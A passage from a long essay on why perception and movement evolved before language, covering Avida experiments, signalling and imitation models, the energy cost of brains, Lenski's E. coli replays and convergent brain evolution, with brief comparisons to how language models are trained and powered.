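| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

EQU never evolved in the 50 populations where it was the only function rewarded, although those populations went through more programs on average (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). This doesn't prove that it was impossible, because even with a true success rate of 5 per cent, there would be about one chance in 13 of seeing no successes in 50 attempts. But the rate was clearly far below the 46 per cent that the team found when every function was rewarded.

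The middle row shows that no particular simpler function was necessary. The 360 populations covered all 36 ways of leaving one or two of the eight simpler functions unrewarded, and EQU evolved at least once under each. Evolving EQU required some advantageous steps, but these differed between populations.

A few populations also crossed fitness valleys. In the one that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, a mutation destroyed one of the simpler functions and cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two programs had that exact set of instructions. A further mutation in one of their offspring then produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In two of the other 22 successful populations, EQU also depended on a mutation that was harmful when it appeared. Such luck is more likely in programs that reproduce asexually,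 because sex tends to break up new combinations of mutations.

### Turing's wolf

Some abilities become useful sooner than others. Language helps a speaker only if somebody understands, but an animal that can tell light from dark, and moves a little towards the better of the two, may find more food or avoid being eaten, whatever the rest of its species can do.

Turing noticed a version of this problem in his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery". He imagined a wolf born with a mutation that gave it a human cortex, the outer part of the brain that people use for most of their thinking. He doubted this would help the wolf, because a cortex is almost useless until something organises it, and no other wolf could teach it anything. (The larger brain would also need much more energy.) The mutation might be more useful, he thought, if wolves already had a parrot-like form of speech and it had, by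 chance, spread through a small community. The wolves could then pass information from one generation to the next. Turing called all this rather speculative, but he had recognised that the value of a brain capable of language depends on whether others have one too.

The neurologist Norman Geschwind later asked how a mutation that improved someone's grammar could have helped if nobody else could follow the improved sentences. Pinker and Bloom (1990), in *Natural Language and Natural Selection*, gave two answers. The speaker's relatives, who would have been the people the speaker talked to most, might have inherited the same mutation. More importantly, people can understand more than they can say. Anyone can work out what "skid crash hospital" means without grammar. If listeners could guess the meaning of a new construction with some effort, selection could favour those who understood it more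 quickly.

Pinker and Bloom also argue that grammar can be useful before it is complete. Pidgins, tourists' phrases, telegrams and the speech of small children all work to some extent, and they vary continuously in how much they can express. Geschwind's problem also disappears if Berwick and Chomsky are right that grammar first helped people to think.

Learning can also make a valley easier to cross. Pinker and Bloom describe a 1987 simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan that was designed to make gradual evolution as difficult as possible. An organism has 20 connections in its brain, each with two possible settings, and gains nothing unless all 20 are right. If genes fix every setting at random, only about one organism in a million succeeds. But suppose genes fix ten connections and the organism tries out random settings for the others, stopping if it finds the combination that works.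 About one organism in a thousand is born with its ten fixed connections right. With a thousand tries, it has about a 62 per cent chance of finding the rest. If a descendant is born with 11 right, the chance rises to 86 per cent. Each additional correct gene is now an advantage because it makes the organism more likely to learn the remaining settings.

Our ancestors may likewise have communicated through learned habits before they had genes that made those habits easy to acquire. But evolution is easier in the simulation than in life, because the simulated organisms benefit as soon as they find the right settings, whereas a speaker also needs others who can understand.

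### Why anyone believed the first speakers

Speakers need listeners who have some reason to believe them. Shouting "leopard" when there is no leopard takes almost no effort, and a liar might use it to scare others away from a fruit tree. If this happened often, listeners would do better to ignore the word. Honest speakers would then gain nothing from using it, and it would disappear.

*Selective scenarios for the emergence of natural language* (Számadó and Szathmáry, 2006) reviews game-theoretic work on honest signalling. Signals that take no effort to produce can stay honest if speaker and listener want the same outcome. If their interests conflict, signals can still stay honest, provided that listeners can check what they hear and punish liars. Language therefore probably began among individuals with shared interests, or with subjects that were easy to check.

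Számadó and Szathmáry tested 11 theories of why language evolved. They asked whether each could explain why early speakers were honest, how the first words got their meaning, why language became so general, and why no other species has it. Theories based on hunting and toolmaking did best, explaining three of the four. None explained why only humans have language. For example, chimpanzees have complicated social lives and would presumably benefit from gossip, and African wild dogs coordinate their hunts without words.

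*The origins of language in teaching*, by the biologist Kevin Laland, suggests that language began as a way to teach relatives. A mother who teaches her child to dig for roots wants the child to succeed, so she has no reason to lie. She can point or mime as she speaks to show the child what a word means. Even a few words, such as "here" and "dig", would be useful. Laland argues that other species have no language because they teach so little, and that our ancestors taught so much because their skills had built up over generations. This is a plausible account of how language started, but it doesn't explain how those skills began to accumulate.

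The social obstacles could explain the long gap between the first eyes and the first words even if language does not require perception or movement. Számadó and Szathmáry distinguish changes that have to wait for the right mutations from changes that have to wait for circumstances in which they would be advantageous. They think language mainly had to wait for the right circumstances, partly because trained apes can learn several hundred words or symbols and combine some of them in new ways. But no ape has learned anything like a full human grammar, so our ancestors' brains must have had to change too. To the extent that Számadó and Szathmáry are right, most animals lacked language because it would not have given them an advantage, and better eyes or limbs would have made little difference.

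### When there is nothing worth imitating

A similar obstacle may have delayed the accumulation of skills. Many animals pick up habits from one another, but mostly habits that each could have learned alone. Few species build on what earlier generations learned, though people have gained much from doing so. In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, Boyd and Richerson (1996) argue that this is because the ability to learn by imitation is very useful only in a population that already has it.

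In one of their models, each animal can try to learn a useful skill by itself, and succeeds with probability *p*. An imitator first watches one randomly chosen member of the previous generation and copies the skill if that animal has it. Otherwise the imitator tries to learn it alone. In each generation there is a probability *e* that the environment changes and makes the old skill useless. Let *D* be the value of the skill, and suppose that copying it costs no more or less than learning it alone. When imitators are rare, the average benefit of being able to imitate is

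*p* × (1 − *e*) × (1 − *p*) × *D*

The first factor is the chance that the animal being watched has the skill, the second is the chance that the skill still works, and the third is the chance that the imitator would have failed to learn it alone. When everyone imitates, the benefit is the same amount divided by

*e* + (1 − *e*) × *p*

This divisor is less than 1, so the benefit is larger. Once someone has learned the skill, others copy it, and it becomes more common with each generation until the environment changes. For example, suppose that one animal in ten can learn the skill alone and the environment changes once in a hundred generations:

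| | Imitators are rare | Everyone imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the animal being watched has the skill | 10% | 92% |
| Average benefit of being able to imitate | 9% of *D* | 82% of *D* |

If the brain machinery for imitation reduces an animal's fitness by 20 per cent of *D*, a population of imitators will keep it, but a few imitators among animals that learn alone will do worse than their neighbours and die out. Selection for imitation can therefore maintain the ability once it is common, but cannot establish it while it is rare. A second model, in which each generation can improve on what it copies, gives the same pattern.

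Boyd and Richerson suggest that imitation began as a side effect of another ability. Understanding what another animal is trying to achieve may help in copying what it does, and that understanding could have evolved earlier because it helped animals predict their companions' behaviour. On this account, our ancestors could evolve imitation even though its early stages brought no benefit by themselves, because an ability with its own immediate advantage had already taken them most of the way.

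*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) likewise proposes that accurate copying may need stricter or rarer conditions than cruder forms of social learning. But the valley may not have been a single wide one. In *How Ice Age Climate Chaos Made Humans Cultural Animals*, an interview with both researchers, Boyd calls it a mistake to think of cumulative culture as either present or absent. He suggests that small bubbles of technology may have appeared, lasted a while and been lost.

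### Stepping stones that become parts

To benefit from language, an animal has to be able to use what it hears. A barnacle cemented to a rock would gain nothing from being told of better food a mile away. This makes it unsurprising that perception and movement came first, even if language does not require them.

A defender of dependency can accept every result in this section and still object that the need for immediate advantage and the need for parts may be the same. Simpler functions gave Lenski's programs an immediate advantage before EQU appeared, and their instructions became part of EQU. In the population that the team examined most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions that it still performed. Both needs therefore led to the same order.

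Language may have evolved in the same way. *What enables human language?* (Arnon, Carmel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that language arose when older abilities changed and combined, with help from cultural transmission, and rejects the idea that a single mutation produced it. If some of those older abilities evolved to control movement, an ancestor that never moved would have lacked them, and would also have gained no advantage from language. This makes it quite likely that the evolution of language depended on perception and movement evolving first.

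Even if language uses parts that first served another ability, it may not need that ability. The same program illustrates this. One of the simplest functions is NAND, in which a program applies a single *nand* operation to two strings and outputs the result. Just before EQU appeared, a mutation destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, but the program still needed the *nand* instruction to perform EQU. Language may likewise need the putamen, or something that does the same job, without needing arms.

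The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when somebody tries to build language without first building perception and movement. If perception and movement only made the intermediate stages advantageous, a designer who can sustain development by other means can leave them out. If they are part of what language is, anything built without them will lack language, whatever resources its designer has. The order of evolution cannot show which explanation is right, because evolution could not have taken a route whose intermediate stages gave no immediate advantage.

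### What a designer can leave out

Lenski and colleagues wrote a program by hand that performed EQU in 19 instructions. The lineages that evolved EQU took between 51 and 721 mutational steps, and the first programs to perform it typically needed at least 28 instructions. The handwritten program couldn't copy itself, so it would have left no offspring in Avida, but this didn't matter because the researchers only wanted a program that performed EQU.

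The shortcut worked because the researchers understood the problem well enough to write down the answer. They still needed at least five *nand* operations, the minimum for EQU. Nobody can write down a language in this way, so engineers who train a language model have to proceed by small improvements, like evolution. But the engineers choose what counts as an improvement, and they can keep training a new network while it still produces gibberish.

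A language model has the other speakers that Turing's wolf lacked. It learns from a vast number of people who already speak, so nobody has to be the first speaker or wait for useful knowledge to build up. Trust is still a problem because a fluent machine can mislead its listeners, but this problem no longer prevents the machine from learning to talk. The model can skip these stages only because our ancestors went through them, as inherited dependency would lead us to expect.

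## The energy cost of brains and the late arrival of large ones

A bigger brain can make an animal cleverer and still reduce its chances of leaving offspring, because brain tissue uses a lot of energy, even during sleep, and the animal has to eat enough to supply it. This suggests another reason why language came after perception and movement. If language needs a large brain, it could evolve only in animals that could find enough food to support one, and finding food takes good senses and limbs.

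### Six kilocalories per billion neurons

The adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives the brain's share of energy use as 3 to 4 per cent in most mammals and about 8 per cent in monkeys and apes.

Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, combined published measurements of glucose use with counts of neurons in mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and people. The number of neurons varied more than a thousandfold, but the energy used per neuron varied by only about 40 per cent. The average was 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. People have about 86 billion, which gives

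86 × 6 = 516 kilocalories a day

This may be too high. A 70-kilogram person uses about 1,700 kilocalories a day at rest, and a fifth of that is only 340. The paper's separate figure for the human brain's oxygen use implies about 380. By any of these estimates, the brain uses as much energy each day as a small meal provides.

A child's brain uses a larger share of the body's energy than an adult's does. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues used brain scans to calculate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood. At birth it was equivalent to 53 per cent of resting energy use in boys and 60 per cent in girls. It peaked later in childhood, at about 65 per cent in both, or more than 40 per cent of all the energy a child needs in a day. The body grew most slowly at the age when the brain needed the most glucose.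 Kuzawa and colleagues infer that human children grow slowly because their brains use so much of the available energy.

### Nine hours of eating

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, asked how long an ape would have to eat each day to run a human brain. They estimated from 11 species of monkeys and apes that an animal weighing *M* kilograms obtains about 25.4 × *M*^0.526 kilocalories per hour of feeding. Its body needs about 70 × *M*^0.75 kilocalories a day. If it has *N* billion neurons, the hours of feeding it needs each day are

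(70 × *M*^0.75 + 6 × *N*) ÷ (25.4 × *M*^0.526)

A 70-kilogram person needs about 2,210 kilocalories, 1,694 for the body and 516 for the brain. Obtaining them at 237 kilocalories an hour takes 9.3 hours, more than two of which are for the brain. Even if the brain used only 380 kilocalories, the total would be almost nine hours.

| Species | Neurons (billions) | Hours of feeding needed on an ape's raw diet |
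|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 33 | 8.8 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 35 | about 7.4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 40 | about 7.4 |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 | more than 8 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 86 | more than 9 |

The neuron counts for extinct species are estimated from skull and body size. Gorillas feed for nearly eight hours a day on average and sometimes for ten, and orangutans lose weight when fruit is scarce. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel therefore think it unlikely that *Homo erectus* or any later human species could have lived on an ape's raw diet.

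Small animals have to feed for much longer than large ones to support the same number of neurons. By the same estimates, a marmoset gets about 10 kilocalories from an hour's feeding and a gorilla about 335. To support an extra billion neurons, the marmoset would have to feed for 35 more minutes a day and the gorilla for about one more minute.

### How people could afford it

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel suggested that cooking made larger brains possible, as the anthropologist Richard Wrangham had already proposed. Cooked food is easier to chew and digest, so it should provide more energy for each hour spent eating. Spending less time eating would also leave more time for activities in which a larger brain was useful.

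Karin Isler, who studies brain evolution, was not convinced. She pointed out in National Geographic's *Why don't apes have bigger brains?* that females of the other great apes are smaller than women, so the argument rests mainly on the gorilla. Gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which provide little energy. An ancestor that ate more meat and fat might have supported a larger brain without cooking.

Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, supported a similar objection with calculations. Their equation allows more energy for an active body but also lets the calories gained per hour vary. At 500 kilocalories an hour, a 70-kilogram person could support 86 billion neurons with about six hours of foraging.

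Cornélio and colleagues also found that the dates fit poorly with the idea that cooking made larger brains possible. *Homo ergaster*, which appeared about 1.9 million years ago, had a brain of 800 to 880 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the size of a chimpanzee's. The oldest site with what the team counts as strong evidence of controlled fire, in Israel, is less than 800,000 years old. Earlier people may have cooked without leaving recognisable traces, but brains seem to have started growing well before cooking was common. The team also reported that mice got no more energy from cooked beef than from raw, though the experiment did not test roots or other plant foods, for which cooking might matter more.

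Another possibility is that our ancestors saved energy elsewhere in the body. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler noted that people have smaller guts than expected for primates of their size. Digestive tissue also uses a lot of energy, so they proposed that a better diet had allowed the gut to shrink and that the saved energy went to the brain. This is the *expensive-tissue hypothesis*. *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* describes the puzzle the hypothesis was meant to solve, which is how people acquired brains that need so much energy without using more energy at rest per kilogram of body weight.

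If brains and guts generally compete for energy, species with relatively large brains should have relatively small guts. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, looked for this pattern in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. They excluded fat from body weight because it adds weight but uses little energy. They found no trade-off between the brain and the gut, or between the brain and any other expensive organ. Potts (2011), in the commentary *Big brains explained*, pointed out that the usual trade-off in mammals was between the brain and fat reserves. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* describes fat and large brains as possible alternative forms of insurance against starvation. An animal with plenty of fat can survive on it when food runs out, while one with a large brain may be clever enough to find other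 food.

Fish give the gut hypothesis more support. Researchers bred guppies for larger brains and found that the males' guts were 20 per cent smaller and the females' 8 per cent smaller, according to Scientific American. The large-brained fish also had 19 per cent fewer offspring. Because the researchers chose which fish bred, this is better evidence of a trade-off than a comparison between species. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues, 2014) found that cichlid species in Lake Tanganyika with bigger brains had smaller guts and invested more in their young. The trade-off exists in some fish, but it isn't a general rule. It could have happened in our ancestors, although the mammal data give no particular reason to think so.

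People may also use more energy than other apes, as Pontzer, Brown and colleagues (2016) argue in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*. If they are right, there is much less of a puzzle for Aiello and Wheeler to solve, because our ancestors could have eaten more without shrinking their other organs. They would then have needed a better way to get food. Raichlen, Wood and colleagues suggest that a major change in how our ancestors obtained food, between about 2.5 and 1.5 million years ago, was probably critical. Hunting and gathering from a home base probably arose in that period.

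Isler and Carel van Schaik generalised these ideas in a framework that *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs* summarises. An animal can support a larger brain by taking in more energy or by spending less on something else, such as other tissues, growth or reproduction. Help from others can provide the extra energy. This help is especially important for human children, who could not gather enough food for themselves at the age when their brains use the most energy. Raichlen and colleagues note that adults have to produce a surplus to support them for years.

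A long childhood delays reproduction. *Slowly but Surely* (2025) reports that larger brains improve the survival of young primates, which could help make up for the delay. These explanations are compatible, since a group that hunted, shared food with its children and eventually cooked would have benefited in all these ways. It is difficult to tell from fossils how much each contributed.

### A model that predicts brain size

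González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, used a mathematical model to investigate why large brains were worth having, a separate question from how people got enough energy for them. In the model, females divide their energy at each age between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body, and this division evolves over the generations. The brain needs as much energy to run as a real one, and uses some of it to learn and remember skills for obtaining food.

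The skills help with four kinds of problem: finding food alone, finding it with a partner, competing with another individual, and competing as a pair against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner kept the metabolic costs fixed and varied the mix of problems. Brains and bodies like those of modern women evolved when about 60 per cent of the problems were solitary, 30 per cent were cooperative and 10 per cent were competition between pairs.

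These percentages describe the conditions under which the model produces a brain of the right size. They do not mean that cooperation caused 30 per cent of human brain growth. In the model, more cooperation makes brains smaller, because individuals can rely on a partner's skills and spend less energy on their own brains. The best match for Neanderthals, whose brains were larger, had only 20 per cent cooperative problems and 80 per cent solitary ones.

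In the model, human-sized brains also evolved only if learning remained worthwhile. If the first few skills provided most of the benefit, a large brain was not worth the energy it used. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept learning useful, because a young person surrounded by skilled adults always has more to learn. But McElreath (2018) pointed out in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that the model doesn't include culture, and that some of its results are sensitive to details such as exactly how skill affects reproduction.

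Using a later version of the model, González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, found that selection directly favours females with more mature egg follicles, rather than larger brains. Brains become larger because, under the right conditions, the genetic changes that increase follicles also tend to enlarge the brain. This result follows partly from the model's assumptions that every female has the same chance of survival and that her fertility depends directly only on her follicles. A model in which clever individuals were better at escaping predators might give a different result.

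González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, compared the model with fossils. The model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six human species fairly well, but not always how they grew to those sizes. In the model, Neanderthal brains reach their final size much too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis* fluctuates between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before stabilizing. The mixture of problems was also chosen to fit the adult sizes, so matching them is weaker evidence than predicting them in advance. The model is useful for testing ideas about brain growth, but it can't yet settle what caused it.

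### Whether language needs a large brain

The energy explanation for why perception and movement evolved before language depends on three claims: large brains use a lot of energy, only animals that are good at getting food can sustain them, and language needs a large brain. There is good evidence for the first two, but the third is much less certain.

Elephants and many whales have larger brains than people but don't have language, so size alone isn't enough. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* notes that these animals have fewer cortical neurons than people, who have about 16 billion. The number of cortical neurons may therefore matter more than the brain's weight. According to *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes*, cognition also depends on how the neurons are organised and connected.

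Brain size looks even less informative in parrots and crows. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported that these birds have far more neurons per gram of brain than primates do. A macaw's brain is about the size of a walnut, but its forebrain has roughly as many neurons as a macaque's. Bird neurons may also use less energy. In 2022 Kaya von Eugen and colleagues measured glucose use in pigeons and estimated that a pigeon's neuron uses about a third as much as a typical mammal's. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need only about 170 kilocalories a day. Nobody knows whether such neurons would work in so large a brain. But Herculano-Houzel calculated the energy a neuron needs from data on rodents and primates, and a more efficient design may have evolved in other animals.

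Some of our relatives had small brains until quite recently. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa roughly 300,000 years ago and had a brain of about 500 cubic centimetres. *Homo floresiensis*, which survived on the Indonesian island of Flores until at least 60,000 years ago, had a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres, within the range for chimpanzees. Archaeologists have found stone tools with its remains. Nobody knows whether either species could talk. If one of them could, language does not need a brain nearly as large as ours. If neither could, their brains may have been too small, or may have lacked some particular change in organisation.

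People provide better evidence that language may not need all 16 billion neurons in the human cortex. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy, and some children who lose the left half early in life still learn to speak. But these children have brains that evolved for language, and our ancestors may have needed a larger brain before selection could organise it for language.

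Language may also have helped brains grow larger. González-Forero and Gardner mention that language, along with teaching, could have helped young people keep learning useful skills, and so made larger brains worthwhile. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, likewise argue that culture drove the growth of brains. A simple form of language might therefore have begun in fairly small brains and helped supply the energy for bigger ones, by improving how people found food and taught their children. In that case, the energy needs of large brains can't explain why language began so late, though they could explain why it took so long to reach its present form.

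The energy that brains use doesn't fully explain even why large ones evolved late. Large animals that could see, move and find plenty of food existed long before people did, and a few million extra neurons would have used very little of their energy. Most of them still didn't evolve brains like ours, presumably because the benefits were too small. The extra energy a larger brain needs determines how useful it has to be before selection will favour it. Something else, such as a difficult food supply or a culture worth learning from, has to make it that useful.

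If language does need many neurons, the energy argument supports evolutionary dependency, but the same argument applies to any brain that uses as much energy. A species would need just as much food if it used such a brain only to recognise smells.

The brain's high energy use could also explain why language shares circuits with movement. Adapting existing neurons takes less energy than growing and maintaining new ones. The putamen may help with both processing sentences and using tools because sharing it saved energy, even if separate circuits would have worked just as well.

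### Power without foraging

A brain that uses 516 kilocalories a day runs on about 25 watts. A single AI chip can draw 700 watts, and a large model needs many of them. Machines therefore use far more power than brains, but they don't have to find their own energy as animals do.

Machines also avoid most of the other limits in this account. A neural network doesn't have to fit inside a skull, and its size doesn't depend on years of bodily growth or on parents who can gather more food than they eat. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles observe that making artificial neural networks larger has been central to recent progress in AI. Engineers can enlarge a network as soon as they have the chips, data and electricity. These cost money, so a company can't keep enlarging its models without some prospect of a return. But customers may pay for translation or computer programs, and the company can use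 that money to buy electricity, so the machine doesn't have to find its own energy.

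## Whether the same order would appear if evolution ran again

The need for immediate advantage and the energy that brains use both suggest that the order was predictable. If it was luck instead, evolution could produce a different order if it ran again.

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist at Harvard, turned this idea into a thought experiment in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape to some early point, erasing everything after it, and letting it run again. Gould doubted that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again", even in a million replays. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that he described the experiment in two ways. Sometimes the replay began from exactly the same conditions, and sometimes a trivial detail was different.

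Gould's claim is about whether people would appear again, not whether language would again come after perception and movement. Even if he is right that almost every replay would lack language, the ancestors of the speakers in the few replays with language might still have been able to see and move before language evolved.

### Many routes and few destinations

The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris disagreed with Gould, arguing that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited", because only a few designs solve a given problem well and natural selection repeatedly produces them. His evidence was *convergence*, the separate evolution of similar features in different lineages. Sabre teeth, for example, evolved at least five times among extinct predators, including once in South American marsupials. Conway Morris (2010) adds in *Evolution* that bacteria and archaea,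 two very old groups of microbes, separately evolved the rotating tails that many of them use to swim.

Such lists are impressive, but Blount and colleagues note that we rarely know how many other lineages faced the same conditions without evolving the same feature. One could also list what evolved only once, and their examples include elephants, chameleons and the human lineage. In New Zealand, where bats were the only native land mammals, plants and animals evolved to look quite unlike those elsewhere, with giant flightless birds and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground.

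Lineages can also do the same job with different parts. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of wood with a hammering beak and a long tongue. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, uses chisel-like teeth and a long, thin finger. Each lineage adapted parts it already had. If language evolved in another lineage, it too might use different parts. This is one reason to doubt that language had to grow out of hand control, even if human language did.

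### Replaying bacteria from the freezer

Biologists have since performed Gould's experiment on a small scale, though he thought nobody could. In 1988 Richard Lenski, who later helped run the Avida experiments, started 12 identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. His team gives them fresh food every day and freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations. The frozen bacteria survive, so researchers can revive them and rerun evolution from any of those points.

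By 2018, after more than 65,000 generations, all 12 populations had evolved larger cells and faster growth, often through mutations in the same genes but rarely through the same mutations. The liquid they grow in contains glucose, which the bacteria eat, and citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one population began to grow on citrate, and their numbers rose several-fold. None of the other 11 populations had evolved this ability by 2018.

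Citrate use might have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or earlier mutations might have prepared this population for it. To find out, Blount and others revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and replayed their evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in populations descended from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later, so something that happened before then had made it more likely.

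Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why citrate use took so long to evolve. According to Blount and colleagues, citrate use would, surprisingly, have been slightly beneficial to the original bacteria. But in the early generations, mutants that were much better at using glucose kept taking over, and any rare citrate user would have lost out to them. Adapting to glucose then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations, some of which apparently helped the bacteria grow on a waste product called acetate, made it slightly beneficial again. By then the big improvements in glucose use were over, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

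Competition therefore caused at least part of the delay. The ability to use citrate could work in the original bacteria, but they were unlikely to keep it. Someone who knew only about the successful population might have concluded that bacteria need tens of thousands of generations of glucose adaptation before they can use citrate.

Other *E. coli* have acquired the ability to grow on citrate without this history. Researchers have occasionally found wild ones that gained it from other bacteria by picking up a *plasmid*, a small piece of DNA. In another laboratory, prolonged and intense selection for citrate use produced further mutants. The wild bacteria resemble speakers who learn from others, as in inherited dependency, since they could skip the long route only because another microbe had already evolved the genes.

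History doesn't always matter this much. After the first 2,000 generations, a team led by Michael Travisano took one bacterium from each of the 12 populations and used it to start three new populations, which lived on the sugar maltose instead of glucose. At first some grew much better than others, but after 1,000 generations most of the differences in fitness had disappeared.

Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 laboratory studies and found that evolution often repeats itself, especially in overall fitness, when populations start out similar. It does so less reliably when the populations have spent longer apart or adapted to conditions that differ more. So finding that abilities evolved in the same order in very distant relatives is better evidence against chance than finding the same pattern in close relatives.

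### Complex brains in three lineages

Vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) are about as distantly related as animals with brains can be, yet all three include species whose brains have many specialised regions. In *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, Coombs and Trestman looked for other features that set these lineages apart by recording whether each of 35 traits was present in them and in 14 other groups of animals, from sponges to worms.

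They identified six traits as pivotal:

- flexible limbs
- eyes that form sharp images
- eyes that can move
- a sense of the body's rotation in three dimensions
- visual areas of the nervous system arranged in layers
- fast movement

These traits help one another. When a fast animal turns, the image in a sharp eye blurs unless the eye turns the opposite way, and the animal needs to sense its rotation to know how far to turn the eye. Holding the image still was probably the original job of eye muscles. Sharp eyes also supply far more information than blurry ones, and the layered visual areas process it. Coombs and Trestman cite an estimate that this takes about a thousand times as much work.

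Lineages generally seem to have acquired simpler traits, such as paired appendages, before the pivotal ones, but at different times. Arthropods had jointed legs more than 500 million years ago, while the fins of fish became legs only about 360 million years ago. Lineages can also become simpler. Some living marine worms have a few of the pivotal traits, and fossils suggest that their ancestors had more complex nervous systems.

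In *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, their reply to critics, Coombs and Trestman (2025) acknowledge that the association rests on only three lineages. Even these may not be fully independent. Similar genes control the growth of eyes and limbs in vertebrates and invertebrates, and biologists still disagree about whether complex brains arose separately or came from a common ancestor.

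Finke, Ponkshe and colleagues object in a commentary that the framework is biased towards human abilities and neglects the environments in which animals evolved. Barton and Barrett object similarly to research on convergence in general. They write that psychologists ask whether crows are "feathered apes" but never whether apes are wingless crows. They argue that because bodies differ so much, we should expect the minds that control them to differ too.

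These are good reasons not to treat an octopus and a crow as having the same kind of mind. They matter less for the claim about order, which requires only that each lineage could perceive and move before it evolved more complex abilities. No known lineage evolved a complex brain while its members were blind and fixed in place.

### Learning new sounds

*Vocal learning*, the ability to acquire new sounds by imitation, is closer to language. Songbirds, parrots, hummingbirds, people, whales and dolphins have it, as do some seals, bats and elephants. In 2012 Angela Stoeger and colleagues described Koshik, an elephant in a South Korean zoo who imitated several Korean words by putting his trunk in his mouth. Vocal learning certainly evolved several times, though biologists disagree about how many, partly because songbirds and parrots are fairly close relatives.

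Vocal learning evolved more than once, but the animals in which it evolved are all vertebrates. They inherited eyes and muscles from ancestors that lived long before any of them could imitate a sound. Perception and movement were therefore bound to come first in every case, so these repeated origins are not separate tests of the order.

In 2008 Gesa Feenders, Erich Jarvis and colleagues reported that in songbirds, parrots and hummingbirds, the brain areas for learned song lie next to areas that are active when the birds move. This supports the idea that vocal learning evolved from the control of movement more than once. But all three kinds of bird inherited much the same movement areas, so vocal learning had a similar starting point each time.

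### Why repetition leaves two explanations standing

A rough calculation shows how much the three lineages with complex brains can tell us. If chance decided whether perception and movement came before complex cognition, as in a coin toss, the probability of that order in all three would be

½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8

Suppose the need for immediate advantage produced the order, and does so with a probability of 0.95 in each lineage. The probability that all three lineages show the order is then 0.95³, or about 0.86. If complex cognition is impossible without perception and movement, that probability is 1.

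The observed order is therefore about seven times as probable under the need for immediate advantage as under chance, but only about 1.2 times as probable under dependency as under the need for immediate advantage. If all three lineages inherited complex brains from one ancestor, they count as only one case, and the factor of seven falls to about two.

Finding the same order in more lineages would make chance even less plausible, but it would do little to distinguish between the other two explanations, because both predict that order each time. The evidence is weaker for language, which has evolved only once.

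### Five ways of moving information through a nervous system

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) propose in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* that a few changes in how information flows through nervous systems each made new abilities possible. This position lies between chance and a fixed progression towards language. Their examples are living animals, none of which is an ancestor of another.

| Flow of information | Example | What it made possible |
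|---|---|---|
| Decentralised: cells pass signals to one another with no central brain | hydras and jellyfish | coordinating a larger body; simple learning |
| Centralised: the senses feed a brain, which sends out commands | flatworms | combining several senses; controlling a body with limbs |
| Recurrent: results return to earlier stages of processing | insects | holding on to information; linking events separated in time |
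| Laminated: several recurrent systems work on the same information in parallel | vertebrates and cephalopods | predicting the results of actions over different lengths of time |
| Reflective: the brain can represent and change its own flow of information | people | learning better ways to approach a task; using symbolic language efficiently |

Barron and colleagues suggest that these changes spread mostly because they saved resources. Connecting ten organs directly to one another takes 45 connections, but connecting each to a central brain takes only ten. An eleventh organ would add ten connections without the brain and one with it. Recurrence also saves tissue, because a signal can pass through the same circuit several times instead of through several circuits. These changes might not have given an animal any new abilities at the time, but its descendants could then evolve some.

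On this view, part of the order would recur every time evolution ran again. For example, feeding results back into a central network is useful only once that network exists. But a lineage might never reach the later stages. Barron and colleagues call the changes "cumulative but not progressive", because a simpler nervous system can survive damage that would disable a more complex one, and many animals do well without a brain.

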